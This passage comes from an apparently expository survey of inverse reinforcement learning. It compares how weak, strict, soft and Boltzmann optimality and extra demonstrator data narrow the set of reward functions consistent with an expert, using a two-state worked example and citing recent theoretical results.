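| Smallest average square | −1.33 | −0.22 | 0.33 | −0.78 |
| Reward depends only on the state, with 0 in A | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

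Under the second reward, the expert likes moving out of A and dislikes moving out of B, while under the last, it likes being in B. The rewards also lead to different behavior if "stay" and "move" swap their effects in A. An agent with the first reward would still choose "move" 80% of the time and so remain in A, while one with the last reward would choose "stay" 80% of the time and so go to B.

Researchers sometimes have evidence for a convention. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option, such as not taking part, may reasonably have an immediate reward of zero. They also note that a researcher with separate data on actual rewards could measure the average reward in each state instead of assuming it.

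### Restrictions that reveal more

The last row of the table is different from the others because it restricts what the expert can care about. Cao and colleagues show that a reward on states alone fits a policy only if one function v satisfies

λ[log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ(E[v(s′)] after a − E[v(s′)] after b)

for every state and every pair of actions. In the example, both states give the same equation, log 4 = ½[v(B) − v(A)], so a state reward exists, and B must earn 2.77 more than A. If the expert instead stayed in B 90% of the time, the left-hand side for B would be log 9, and no state reward would fit.

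When a state reward exists, it is unique up to a constant if the environment links the states closely enough. With deterministic transitions, this means that chains of links must connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state has one action that leads to the first and another that leads to the second. The two-state example meets this condition because A has one action that leads to A and another that leads to B. Adversarial IRL is a popular method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Kang finds that it recovers state rewards under similar conditions, but only if transitions are deterministic and its training problem is solved exactly.

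A known end date can also help distinguish between rewards. Kim and colleagues study soft-optimal experts in problems with a fixed number of steps, deterministic transitions and a reward that stays the same throughout. Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts in A and makes only two decisions. Its probabilities at the second decision depend only on the immediate rewards, because there are no later rewards to consider. An agent rewarded for being in B would then choose evenly between staying and moving in either state. An agent with the shaped version of that reward, which pays 1 for moving from A, would move from A 73% of the time. Their behavior therefore distinguishes the two rewards, which was impossible when the problem went on forever.

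The second decision reveals the difference between the two rewards within each state. The first then reveals how strongly the agent prefers to make its final decision in B rather than A. This fixes the rewards in one state relative to those in the other, so all the rewards are known up to a constant.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from any state to any other and the problem is long enough, the reward can be identified up to a constant if and only if the lengths of all possible cycles have no common divisor above 1. This condition is met if there is at least one state where the agent can remain, so they advise a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze to let the mouse stay still.

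If the agent had to change state at every step, every cycle would have an even length. Adding an amount to the rewards in A and subtracting the same amount, adjusted for discounting, from those in B would then change every path's total by the same amount. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions when the actions have varied enough effects. However, the observer needs many recordings that run to the end, and the expert must know when the end is coming.

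### Boltzmann rationality

A Boltzmann-rational agent also takes better actions more often. In state s, it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(A*(s,a)/λ), where A*(s,a) is the action's advantage under an ordinary optimal policy. It therefore evaluates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, although it will not. A soft-optimal agent takes its own future randomness into account and values it.

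Suppose an agent receives zero reward everywhere and must choose between a room with one exit and a room with ten. The problem ends when it takes an exit. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each room with equal probability. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 and γ = 1/2 gets an entropy bonus for choosing among the ten exits, which is worth ½ log 10 ≈ 1.15 after discounting, so it picks the room with ten exits 76% of the time.

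Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that the policy from either model determines the reward up to potential shaping and a change they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states without altering the average. When the reward depends only on the state and action, as here, S′-redistribution has no effect, so the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping.

The two models leave the same amount of ambiguity, but they can admit different rewards. Inverting the Boltzmann model means replacing λ log π(a|s) in the formula with λ log[π(a|s)/π(a*|s)], where a* is the expert's most frequent action in that state. For the 80/20 expert, this adds 0.22 everywhere, so both models admit the same rewards. If the expert stays in B 90% of the time, the change is 0.22 in A and 0.11 in B. No shaping term can produce that difference, so no reward fits the expert under both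 models. Likewise, an observer who sees an agent pick the larger room 76% of the time would infer indifference under one model and a clear preference under the other.

### Two arguments for soft optimality

One defence appeals to the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose an observer knows only some averages of the expert's behaviour, such as a driver's mean speed and mean distance from the next car. Many policies match those averages. The principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds the fewest assumptions to what the observer knows. The result is a softmax policy whose reward is a weighted sum of speed and distance.

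This is a good reason for an observer to predict behaviour with a softmax policy, but it isn't evidence that drivers value randomness or that the weights are their preferences.

The principle is also easy to misapply. A common version gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its transition probabilities times the exponential of its total reward. Cao and colleagues note that this matches a soft-optimal agent only when transitions are deterministic. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample with two states, where the next state is random whatever the agent does and the agent spends half its time in each. If one state gives 1 more reward than the other, the formula predicts that the agent will spend 73% of its time there, as if its actions could affect the transitions.

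The other defence comes from economics, where dynamic discrete choice models describe, for example, workers choosing between job offers. In these models, each action carries a bonus at each step, which the agent sees before choosing but the observer never sees. The agent takes the action with the highest total value. An expert who stays in A one time in five may have done so because the bonus for staying was large enough on those occasions.

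If the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability that action a is the best option is exactly the softmax probability. The expected value of the best option also has the logarithmic form of the soft Bellman equation. Kang proves that, with a suitable scale and a mean of zero for the bonuses, the two models produce the same policy from the same reward. It is therefore impossible to tell from recorded states and actions which model produced them.

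This defence is stronger as an account of the agent because it doesn't assume that the agent likes randomness. Its weak point is the assumption that the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which economists chose largely because it simplifies the formulas. It also assumes that the bonuses are independent from one step to the next, but a worker's dislike of a long commute, which the economist doesn't observe, will probably persist from day to day.

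### How much depends on the form of the noise

Under soft optimality, an expert's deviations reveal how much better its usual action is, because their frequency is assumed to depend on the difference in value between actions. If the expert instead always intends the best action but slips 20% of the time, however much reward the slip loses, its behavior shows only that the usual action is better. Skalse and colleagues make this point about people who compare pairs of trajectories. Boltzmann noise in people's answers reveals the sizes of differences in reward, but many other kinds of noise would not.

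Smaller changes to the noise also affect the inferred values. Suppose an expert choosing between two actions takes its usual one 80% of the time in one state and 99% in another. The gap in value between the actions is 3.3 times as large in the second state if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, and 2.8 times as large if they are normally distributed.

The observer must also know the temperature, λ. Multiplying both the reward and λ by ten leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour can't determine the two separately. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting λ to 1 and measuring rewards in those units. This is harmless for a single expert with a constant temperature, but it makes comparisons between people unreliable, since someone who deviates less may care more or may be less erratic. The temperature could also vary between states. If an expert takes its usual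 action 80% of the time in A and 90% in B, no state reward fits its behaviour at a single temperature, but one does if the temperature is about 1.6 times as high in A as in B.

The discount factor raises a similar problem. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites another result of Magnac and Thesmar, that choice probabilities can't separate the discount factor from current rewards without restrictions on preferences. For the 80/20 expert with a state reward, B earns 2.77 more than A if γ is 0.5, but 1.54 more if γ is 0.9.

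No finite reward fits an expert who never deviates, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. As the probability of the usual action rises from 0.8 to 0.99 and then to 0.999999, the difference between the state rewards for B and A grows from 2.77 to 9.2 and then to 27.6. In practice, an observer who sees no deviation in 100 visits to a state can be 95% confident that the expert deviates less than 3% of the time. At λ = 1, the usual action is then worth at least 3.5 more than the other. This minimum gap works like a margin, except that the data and the noise model determine its size instead of the observer.

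### A stricter definition or a different behavioural model

A stricter definition of optimality would keep some of the weakly feasible rewards and exclude the rest. Soft optimality instead excludes all of them whenever the expert takes every action but not equally often. For example, because the 80/20 expert takes every action, its weakly feasible set contains only the zero reward and its shaped versions. The soft-optimal policy for each of those rewards is uniform, and the expert's policy is not. Every reward that soft optimality admits for this expert is therefore one that weak optimality excludes.

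Soft optimality leads to a stricter definition in the limit as λ falls to zero. The soft-optimal policy then approaches the optimal policy with the most entropy, which is maximally supportive because it takes every optimal action. Under the penalty for staying in A, for example, the limiting policy always moves from A but stays in B only 57% of the time. The figure is above one half because B offers a choice of optimal actions and A does not. An expert who always stays in B therefore can't have that reward. For experts who take one action per state, requiring the expert's policy to be this limit is the same as requiring strict optimality. But the limit loses information about how much worse an action is, since the probability of any worse action goes to zero.

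The economists' model offers another way to keep the ordinary meaning of "optimal". If the state includes the private bonuses, the expert is optimal in the usual sense in this larger problem, and its choice is almost always the only optimal one because exact ties have zero probability. The assumption that the bonuses for different actions have the same distribution then rules out the zero reward. Without it, the reward could be zero and the expert could still move from A 80% of the time, because moving brings the larger bonus that often.

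Soft optimality is therefore better described as a different behavioural model. It predicts how often an agent with a given reward will take each action, so recordings of the agent's behaviour can rule out particular rewards. They can't rule out the model itself if rewards may depend on both states and actions. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, some reward fits any policy that takes every action, and the reward selected by a normalisation need not be the agent's own if the model is wrong. A restriction such as making rewards depend only on states allows recordings to contradict the restricted model, but the cause might be the expert's preferences about actions, a varying temperature or a different kind of noise.

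## Keeping the whole set of rewards, or shrinking it with more data

Strict optimality, margins and soft optimality all exclude rewards that the ordinary definition allows. One could instead keep the ordinary definition and report every reward that satisfies it. The best argument for this is that choosing a definition because it shrinks the feasible set replaces missing information with an assumption. In the two-state example with rewards on states, the expert's behaviour shows that B is at least as good as A. Requiring strict optimality adds the claim that B is better, without any new evidence. If the expert is indifferent and goes to B out of habit, that claim is false, and more recordings of the same behaviour would never reveal the error.

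### Partial identification

Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data narrow it down to a set of values but not to a single one. Skalse and colleagues apply this idea to rewards, following the econometricians Charles Manski and Elie Tamer. They observe that researchers have usually responded to ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward fits, but they prefer to describe all the rewards that still fit under each set of assumptions, so that practitioners can judge whether the rewards are narrowed down enough for their purpose.

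On their view, the data are enough if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same answer in the intended application. For example, data that determine a reward only up to potential shaping are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but not to tell whether the expert likes being in B or likes moving there.

### Estimating the set

Metelli and colleagues estimated the feasible set itself, which postpones choosing a reward. In a small environment, the observer samples every state and action, estimates the transitions and the expert's policy, and puts the estimates into the feasible-set formula. Their work on margins showed that small errors in the transitions then cause only small errors in the set.

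The number of samples needed grows with the number of states, at most quadratically. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that this growth is unavoidable in large environments, even when the reward has a very simple form. In its example, an agent makes a single decision in one of S states. The observer knows that the first action earns θ in every state and the second earns 0, so the only unknown is θ, a number between −1 and 1.

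If the expert takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in even one state, both actions must be equally good, so θ must be 0. An observer who has missed a single state can't tell these cases apart. With a million states, estimating the set therefore takes at least a million observations of the expert. Finding a good policy for a known reward is much easier, because with this kind of structure the difficulty doesn't depend on the number of states.

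### Reward compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues solve this problem by replacing membership of the set with a degree of fit. They score each reward by how much the expert loses under it:

loss = (best possible expected return) − (expert's expected return)

A loss of zero means the reward is feasible. In the example with a million states, suppose every state is equally likely and θ is 1. An expert who takes the second action in one state loses only one millionth, so it hardly matters whether the observer has seen that state.

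The score also distinguishes rewards that almost explain the expert's choice from rewards that explain it badly. In another example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup isn't feasible, and neither is a reward of 0, 1 and 0. The expert loses 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second, so the first fits much better. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup in the first reward leaves the loss at 0.01, since choosing the muffin doesn't show how the expert ranks the other two.

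The algorithm accepts a proposed reward if the estimated loss is below a threshold. It estimates the expert's return from recordings and the best possible return from its own exploration. When transitions and rewards are weighted sums of d known features, the amount of exploration needed grows with d², not with the number of states. If the estimates are accurate to within ε, lowering the threshold by ε prevents false acceptances, and raising it by ε prevents false rejections.

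Allowing the expert a small loss moves in the opposite direction to strict optimality. Any positive threshold on the loss enlarges the feasible set, and the zero reward still has zero loss. Whether a reward passes also depends on its scale. Suppose an expert starts in B and stays there, and the reward is 1 for being in A. The best policy goes to A and earns 1, so the expert's loss is 1. Dividing the reward by 1,000 reduces the loss to 0.001, which passes a threshold of 0.01, although the best policy is still to go to A. Dividing the loss by the difference in return between the best and worst policies would remove this effect, but it would leave constant rewards without a score because that difference is zero.

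### Observing less skilled agents

More data can also shrink the set of rewards without changing the definition of optimality. A racing team, for instance, has recordings of professional drivers, test drivers and trainees. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who sees one optimal expert and several less skilled agents with the same reward. For each less skilled agent, the observer knows an upper bound ξ on how far the agent's value falls below the expert's from any starting state.

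Since a difference in value between policies is an expected discounted sum of advantages, each less skilled agent adds a limit on the penalties ζ in the feasible-set formula:

Σ D(s) π(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ξ

The sum covers all states and all actions that the optimal expert avoids. D(s) is the expected discounted number of times the agent visits s, and π(a|s) is how often it takes action a there. (Written out state by state, the paper's version sums over actions that the less skilled agent never takes, which must be a misprint.) No term is negative, so each penalty has its own upper limit:

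ζ(s,a) ≤ ξ / [D(s) π(a|s)]

We can add a second agent to the two-state example with rewards between 0 and 1. This agent always stays where it is, and its value is known to be at most 0.2 below the expert's. Starting in A, it makes the same mistake on every step, so D(A) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The penalty for staying in A is therefore at most 0.2/2 = 0.1, whereas without this agent it could be as large as 1. If rewards depend only on the state, the penalty is half of r(B) − r(A), so r(B) can exceed r(A) by at most 0.2.

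An agent provides useful information if it behaves differently from the expert and does almost as well. An agent that copies the expert adds nothing. In this example, an agent that stays in A only 10% of the time also adds nothing, because the limit on the penalty is then 1.9. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set never takes less data in the worst case than estimating the original one, and can take much more if the extra agents choose among many actions at random.

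An upper limit on an agent's loss excludes rewards under which the loss from its mistakes would be too large. These are at the opposite end of the set from the rewards that a margin excludes. The limit keeps the zero reward, under which the loss is always zero. Excluding this and other constant rewards requires a lower limit on the loss. Lazzati and colleagues allow for one by defining a feasible set for an agent whose loss lies between two known values. The next table shows the effect of adding each limit when the state rewards lie between 0 and 1.

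| Evidence | r(B) − r(A) | Share of all state rewards | Constant rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert only | 0 to 1 | 50% | Pass |
| Second agent loses at most 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 18% | Pass |
| Second agent loses between 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 8.5% | Fail |

The approach in the last row has the same effect as a margin, but it gets the minimum gap from knowledge of an agent's performance. That knowledge has to be in the units of the unknown reward, so if we only have an upper limit on an agent's loss, dividing a reward by ten can make it satisfy the limit without changing what the agent prefers. Knowing that one agent loses at least 0.1 and another at most 0.2 is more informative, because the second agent then loses at most twice as much as the first, however the reward is scaled.

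### Data with no optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit εₖ on its loss, and a reward is feasible if every demonstrator's loss is within its limit. Rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes their scale. Losses are averages per step, weighted by the discount factor.

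Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's loss exceeds its declared limit under some previously feasible reward. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used 20 state-action pairs in total, and the new one spends 40% of its discounted time on other pairs. A reward of 1/20 on each of the original 20 pairs and 0 elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal. The new demonstrator loses 0.4/20 = 0.02 under this reward, so a limit below 0.02 excludes the reward.

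The paper measures how well the set recovers the true reward by the largest loss that a truly optimal policy incurs under any reward in the set. One theorem shows that this loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal. Another shows that it is small even if every demonstrator performs poorly, provided that together they expose each bad reward and their declared limits are nearly exact.

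However, a small loss doesn't mean that the rewards in the set rank policies correctly. Mixing one part of any reward with nine parts of the constant reward divides every policy's loss by ten. No loss can exceed 1 on this scale, so if every declared limit is 0.1, the mixture always meets them all, even if the original reward ranks all policies in the wrong order. The worst loss therefore can't fall to zero unless at least one demonstrator has a declared limit of zero.

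In practice, the method also needs its selection rule, which chooses the reward that maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a poor baseline policy. One experiment tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that shorten the route to a goal. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps and had a declared limit of 0.1. In the first case, demonstrator k knew how to use the first k portals, so demonstrator 20 was optimal. In the second, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The comparison method used maximum entropy to fit one reward to the pooled data. The table gives the loss of the optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

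| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one portal, the pooled method barely improved, because it favours whatever most demonstrators do, and at any given portal 19 of the 20 did the wrong thing. One weakness of the measure is that a constant reward would score zero, the best possible score.

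A second experiment avoided this weakness. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to evaluate answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The researchers measured how often the trained model preferred a correct answer to one with at most one wrong call, so a constant reward would score 0.5. The feasible-set method's score rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323. Both experiments test the selected reward, so they are evidence for the set and the selection rule together.

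### A penalty on unobserved actions

The constant reward remains feasible under this method, and the paper proposes an extra condition to discourage it. If no demonstrator ever takes some action in some state, that action must look worse than the best option by at least δ. It follows that any policy loses at least

δ × (share of its time on unobserved state-action pairs) − (smallest εₖ)

If the expert is optimal and visits every state, the smallest limit is zero and the condition is exactly a margin. In the two-state example, the unobserved actions are staying in A and moving out of B, and each needs an advantage of −δ or lower. The method therefore assumes strictness, even though it was designed to use data to shrink the set of rewards.

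With imperfect demonstrators, the condition can be too weak or too strong. If every declared limit is at least δ, the constant reward still passes. If δ is much larger than the smallest limit, the condition can exclude the true reward. Suppose the optimal policy spends 30% of its time on state-action pairs that no demonstrator has used. That policy has zero true loss, so the true reward fails whenever δ is more than about 3.3 times the smallest limit. In the grid, using a portal counts as a mistake under the condition until someone demonstrates it, although it may be the best route.

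Comparisons between demonstrators are a better way to exclude constant rewards than the penalty, because they rest on evidence about performance, while the penalty relies on an absence of observations. If one demonstrator is known to beat a second by 0.05, and the second to beat a third by 0.1, then the first must beat the third by at least 0.15 under any feasible reward, which no constant reward can satisfy. The paper includes such comparisons as an option.

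### Averaging over the set

An observer may need to act without getting more data. For this case, Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible rewards. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over these rewards equals its value under their mean, the centroid of the set. The observer can therefore plan with that single reward.

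The set of rewards is unbounded, so averaging over it requires bounding it first. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 gives some policies more weight than others before anyone has observed the expert. If the four rewards in the two-state example are drawn uniformly from that range, always staying is optimal 14% of the time, and each of the other three policies is optimal 29% of the time. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and advantages, which gives every deterministic policy the same weight.

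After rescaling, the centroid is then a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. This is because V in the feasible-set formula is as likely to be positive as negative, so the shaping terms average to zero, and the penalties all have the same average. For soft-optimal experts who visit every state, the centroid is log π.

These are the rewards from earlier sections that only restate the policy. They are easy to estimate, since the observer only has to see what the expert does in each state it visits. If there are 20 such states and each trajectory has at least a 5% chance of reaching each one, 120 sufficiently long trajectories give the exact centroid with 95% confidence. However, the centroid is an average of many rewards that explain the expert's behavior, and it may not be a good explanation itself.

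Lazzati and Metelli simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid with four directional actions and one for staying put. They computed centroids from an expert's exact policy, then reversed the effects of the directional actions. They compared each resulting policy with one that matches the expert's frequencies of states and actions as closely as possible. The two looked similar. Under both, the agent tried to replay the expert's actions, but the centroid gave equal importance to every state the expert had visited. The simulations did not test whether the expert would have wanted this behaviour. In the two-state example with the actions swapped in A, the centroid makes an agent choose "move" for ever and never reach B, which is a failure if the expert wanted to be there.

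### Choosing a reward for a new setting

People who favour stricter definitions can reply that keeping the whole set only delays the choice. Lazzati and Metelli agree that, without additional information, acting in a new environment requires some criterion for choosing a policy. Predicting behaviour is even harder, because the weakly feasible set always contains the zero reward, so the set alone can't rule out any behaviour in any new environment. With rewards on states, strict optimality does let us predict that the agent will go to B in the swapped environment.

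In the same example, keeping the zero reward in the set makes predictions vaguer but does not make the choice of action worse. Going to B is optimal for every weakly feasible reward, including the constant ones. An agent acting on the expert's behalf can therefore go to B without deciding whether the expert cares, since nothing is lost if the expert is indifferent.

When rewards depend on both states and actions, different feasible rewards favour different policies. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1. In the swapped environment, choosing "move" in A for ever is 3.3 better than going to B and staying there under one feasible reward, but 3 worse under another. Tiny changes make both rewards strictly feasible, so requiring strict optimality doesn't determine which policy to choose either.

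Skalse and colleagues prove a more extreme result for rewards that can also depend on the next state. If any state-action pair's transition probabilities change, its average reward in the new environment could be anything, even if the observer knows the value of every action in the old one. In the two-state example, staying in B never leads to A in the old environment, so the reward for that transition is unconstrained. If staying in B leads to A 1% of the time in the new environment, a reward of −1,000 for that transition lowers the average reward for staying by about 10, and a reward of 1,000 raises it by about 10.

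## How much ambiguity each definition leaves

When rewards depend on states and actions, the feasible-set formula lets us count how many numbers an observer still doesn't know. There is one free value V(s) for each state and one free penalty for each action the expert never takes. Under weak optimality the feasible set therefore has

S + (number of state-action pairs the expert never uses)

dimensions. Nothing is counted twice, because a reward has only one value function and one set of advantages for a given expert.

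For an expert who takes one action per state, this gives the full SK dimensions from the first section. Each extra action the expert takes in a state must be exactly as good as the others taken there, which removes one dimension. If the expert sometimes takes each of the actions in every state, S dimensions remain.

Strict optimality removes only boundary points from the set of possible rewards, so the set's dimension stays the same. Requiring a margin also leaves the dimension unchanged, unless the margin is the largest the reward scale allows. Soft optimality determines the penalties from the expert's action frequencies and leaves one unknown per state. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that this unknown remains because a softmax policy depends only on the differences between the Q values of the actions in a state, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the policy.

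The table gives the number of dimensions for three experts in the two-state example, where a reward consists of four numbers. "None" means no reward fits.

| Definition | Moves from A, stays in B | Tosses a coin in A, stays in B | Takes its usual action 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Strict | 4 | None | None |
| Maximally supportive | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Soft, λ known | None | None | 2 |
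| Soft, λ unknown | None | None | 3 |

For the deterministic expert, a stricter definition doesn't remove any dimensions. The expert's randomness removes up to two, even under weak optimality. But for the 80/20 expert, the two dimensions that weak optimality leaves contain only the zero reward and its shaped versions. Soft optimality also leaves two, but these contain rewards that explain why the expert prefers one action. What we can learn from an expert's randomness therefore matters more than strictness, if we model the randomness correctly.

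An unknown λ adds a dimension of ambiguity, but it is fairly harmless. An observer who assumes λ is 1 when it is 3 infers a third of the true reward, plus a shaping term. Skalse and Abate prove that this mistake never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies.

The count also depends on the class of rewards. With rewards on states, the two-state example has two unknowns, and the deterministic expert leaves both undetermined under weak and strict optimality. The 80/20 expert leaves one undetermined under soft optimality, because only constant shaping terms are the same for both actions. If rewards can depend on the state, action and next state, there are eight unknowns, and soft optimality leaves six dimensions undetermined. Two come from shaping and four from S′-redistribution, which generally contributes SK(S − 1) dimensions. With ten states and four actions, soft optimality leaves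 10 of 40 dimensions undetermined for rewards on state-action pairs, but 370 of 400 for rewards that also depend on the next state.

These counts assume that the expert can reach every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for soft-optimal experts, rewards in states the expert never reaches are also unconstrained, so an unreachable state adds K dimensions of ambiguity instead of one.

### The same count as a picture

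*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes the feasible set geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which the policy uses each state-action pair. A policy's expected return is the sum of each coordinate times the corresponding reward, so a reward function defines a direction, and the optimal policies are the points furthest in that direction.

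If the agent can start in either state, the points in the two-state example fill a flat four-sided figure, with one deterministic policy at each corner. A corner remains the furthest point when the direction tilts slightly in any way, so a deterministic expert leaves all four dimensions of ambiguity. The coin-tosser is on an edge, so the direction has to be perpendicular to that edge. The 80/20 expert is inside the figure and can be optimal only if the direction is perpendicular to the whole figure, so that every policy earns the same. The directions perpendicular to the whole figure are the shaping terms.

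Strict optimality excludes the reward directions in which the expert's corner ties with another corner. These directions are the outer faces of a solid cone, so removing them does not make the cone narrower.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

A large feasible set is a problem only if its reward functions lead to different answers to the question we care about. Otherwise, in the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the application tolerates the ambiguity.

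Processing the data can't remove ambiguity about the reward. If two rewards produce the same Q values, anything computed from those Q values, including a softmax policy, is also the same for both. No algorithm can use that policy to tell the two rewards apart.

Reproducing the expert's behaviour in the same environment is an undemanding application. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study, including soft-optimal behaviour and noisy comparisons between trajectories, are sufficient for finding an optimal policy, and so is maximally supportive behaviour.

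Weak optimality alone doesn't let us infer the optimal policies from behaviour, because it admits the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour fails to determine the optimal policies under any rule by which agents sometimes leave out optimal actions. Suppose an agent leaves out an optimal action under some reward. Some other reward makes the actions it did take the only optimal ones. If the agent takes all of them under the new reward, the two rewards produce the same behaviour but have different optimal policies. If it leaves some out again, we can repeat the argument with a third reward, and so on until no more actions can be left out, since an agent must take at least one in each state.

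If we only want to imitate the expert, we may not need the right reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2004 result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With such a reward, a policy's return depends only on its expected discounted total of each feature. A learner that matches the expert's totals therefore gets the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. For example, a car that matches a driver's totals for speed and distance does as well as the driver by the driver's standards, even if no one knows how the driver weighs the two.

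*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that many papers can ignore the ambiguity for this kind of reason. Some of them choose a reward by maximising a margin, but only as a heuristic for finding one convenient for imitation. This is a sensible use of a margin, and it doesn't require the margin to reflect the expert's preferences.

### Knowing the best policy but not the ranking

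I will compare two rewards in the two-state example. The "staying reward" is 1 for staying in B, and the "moving reward" is 1 for moving in A and −1 for moving in B. Both are zero otherwise.

Both rewards are strictly feasible. Under the staying reward, the advantages of staying in A and moving out of B are −1/2 and −3/2. Under the moving reward, both are −1/2.

The same policy is best under both rewards, but the ranking of the other policies differs. The table shows each policy's expected return if the agent is equally likely to start in A or B.

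| Policy | Staying reward | Moving reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A, stay in B (the expert) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always stay | 1 | 0 |
| Always move | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in A, move from B | 0 | −0.5 |

Always staying is better than always moving under the staying reward, and the two are equally good under the moving reward. A penalty of 1 for staying in A and ½ for moving out of B would make always moving better than always staying, and the expert's policy would still be the only optimal one.

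Skalse and Abate prove in Proposition 49 that this happens in every environment, unless there is only one state and two actions. For any transitions and discount factor, some pair of rewards has exactly the same optimal actions in every state but ranks policies differently. The proof works by counting. With two actions, either or both can be optimal in a state, so two states allow only 3 × 3 = 9 observations. These can't distinguish all the possible rankings, because there are infinitely many. In the two-state example, every ratio between the penalties for staying in A and moving out of B gives a different ranking if we include policies that randomise.

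In the exceptional case, knowing that one of two actions is better determines the ranking of all policies, because a policy is better the more often it takes that action. Some observations also determine the ranking in larger problems. For example, if every action is optimal in every state, all policies are equally good.

The ranking matters when the best policy is unavailable. Suppose an expert at a crossroads always goes to the best of three places. Under strict optimality, we know that the other two are worse, but we don't know which of them to choose if the road to the best one closes. Skalse and colleagues add that, in practice, reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it helps if the reward also ranks the imperfect ones correctly.

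Soft optimality with a known λ fixes the ranking of policies, because a soft-optimal policy then determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and neither changes the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by these two transformations and positive rescaling.

They also propose a way to measure how far apart two rewards are. Their standard version removes the parts of each reward that have no effect on the ranking, rescales what remains to length 1, and takes half the distance between the two rescaled rewards. The result is 0 if the rewards give the same ranking and 1 if they give opposite rankings. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little as measured by the other.

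On this scale, the feasible set for the deterministic expert in the two-state example is about 0.78 wide under weak optimality. The extremes are a penalty only for staying in A and a penalty only for moving out of B. Strict optimality excludes both, but it allows rewards arbitrarily close to them, so its set is just as wide. Requiring that neither penalty be more than twice the other would reduce the width to 0.36, but this relative margin assumes something about the expert that its behaviour doesn't show. Under soft optimality, the width is zero.

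### Acting after the environment changes

Now swap the effects of the two actions in A, as in the first section, so that "stay" leads to B.

Under the staying reward, choosing "stay" in A is worth 0 now and half of 2 later, for a total of 1. Choosing "move" once and then going to B is worth 1/2, so "stay" is the better choice.

The moving reward still recommends "move", as we saw earlier. Repeating it in A is worth 2, while going to B is worth 0.

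Both rewards passed the strict test with gaps of at least 1/2, but an agent in A that plans with the wrong one earns 0. It could have earned 1 if the expert's true reward is the staying reward, or 2 if it is the moving reward.

A soft-optimal expert would let us tell these two rewards apart in the original environment. With λ = 1, an expert with the staying reward moves from A 59% of the time and stays in B 79% of the time. With the moving reward, both figures are 62%. But they are also 62% for an expert rewarded for being in B, because the moving reward is the shaped version of that reward. After the swap, the moving reward and the reward for being in B rank policies differently, and the distance between them on Skalse and Abate's scale rises from 0 to 0.84. So a definition can fix the whole ranking of policies in one environment and still leave rewards that favor opposite behavior in another.

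Smaller changes can be safer. Suppose the actions in A swap effects only with probability p on each step. An agent rewarded for being in B picks the action more likely to lead there, which is "move" as long as p is below 1/2. An agent with the moving reward picks "move" for every p, so the two rewards lead to the same choice until p reaches 1/2.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss from using an inferred reward in a new environment, for soft-optimal experts with rewards on state-action pairs. If the observer knows the expert's policy exactly, the bound is proportional to the square of the change in the transition probabilities and to the square of the largest distance between two permitted rewards. It therefore gives no guarantee if rewards can be arbitrarily large. Exact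 transfer to every nearby environment requires knowing the reward up to a constant, which requires either a restriction, such as rewards that depend only on states, or experts in several environments.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

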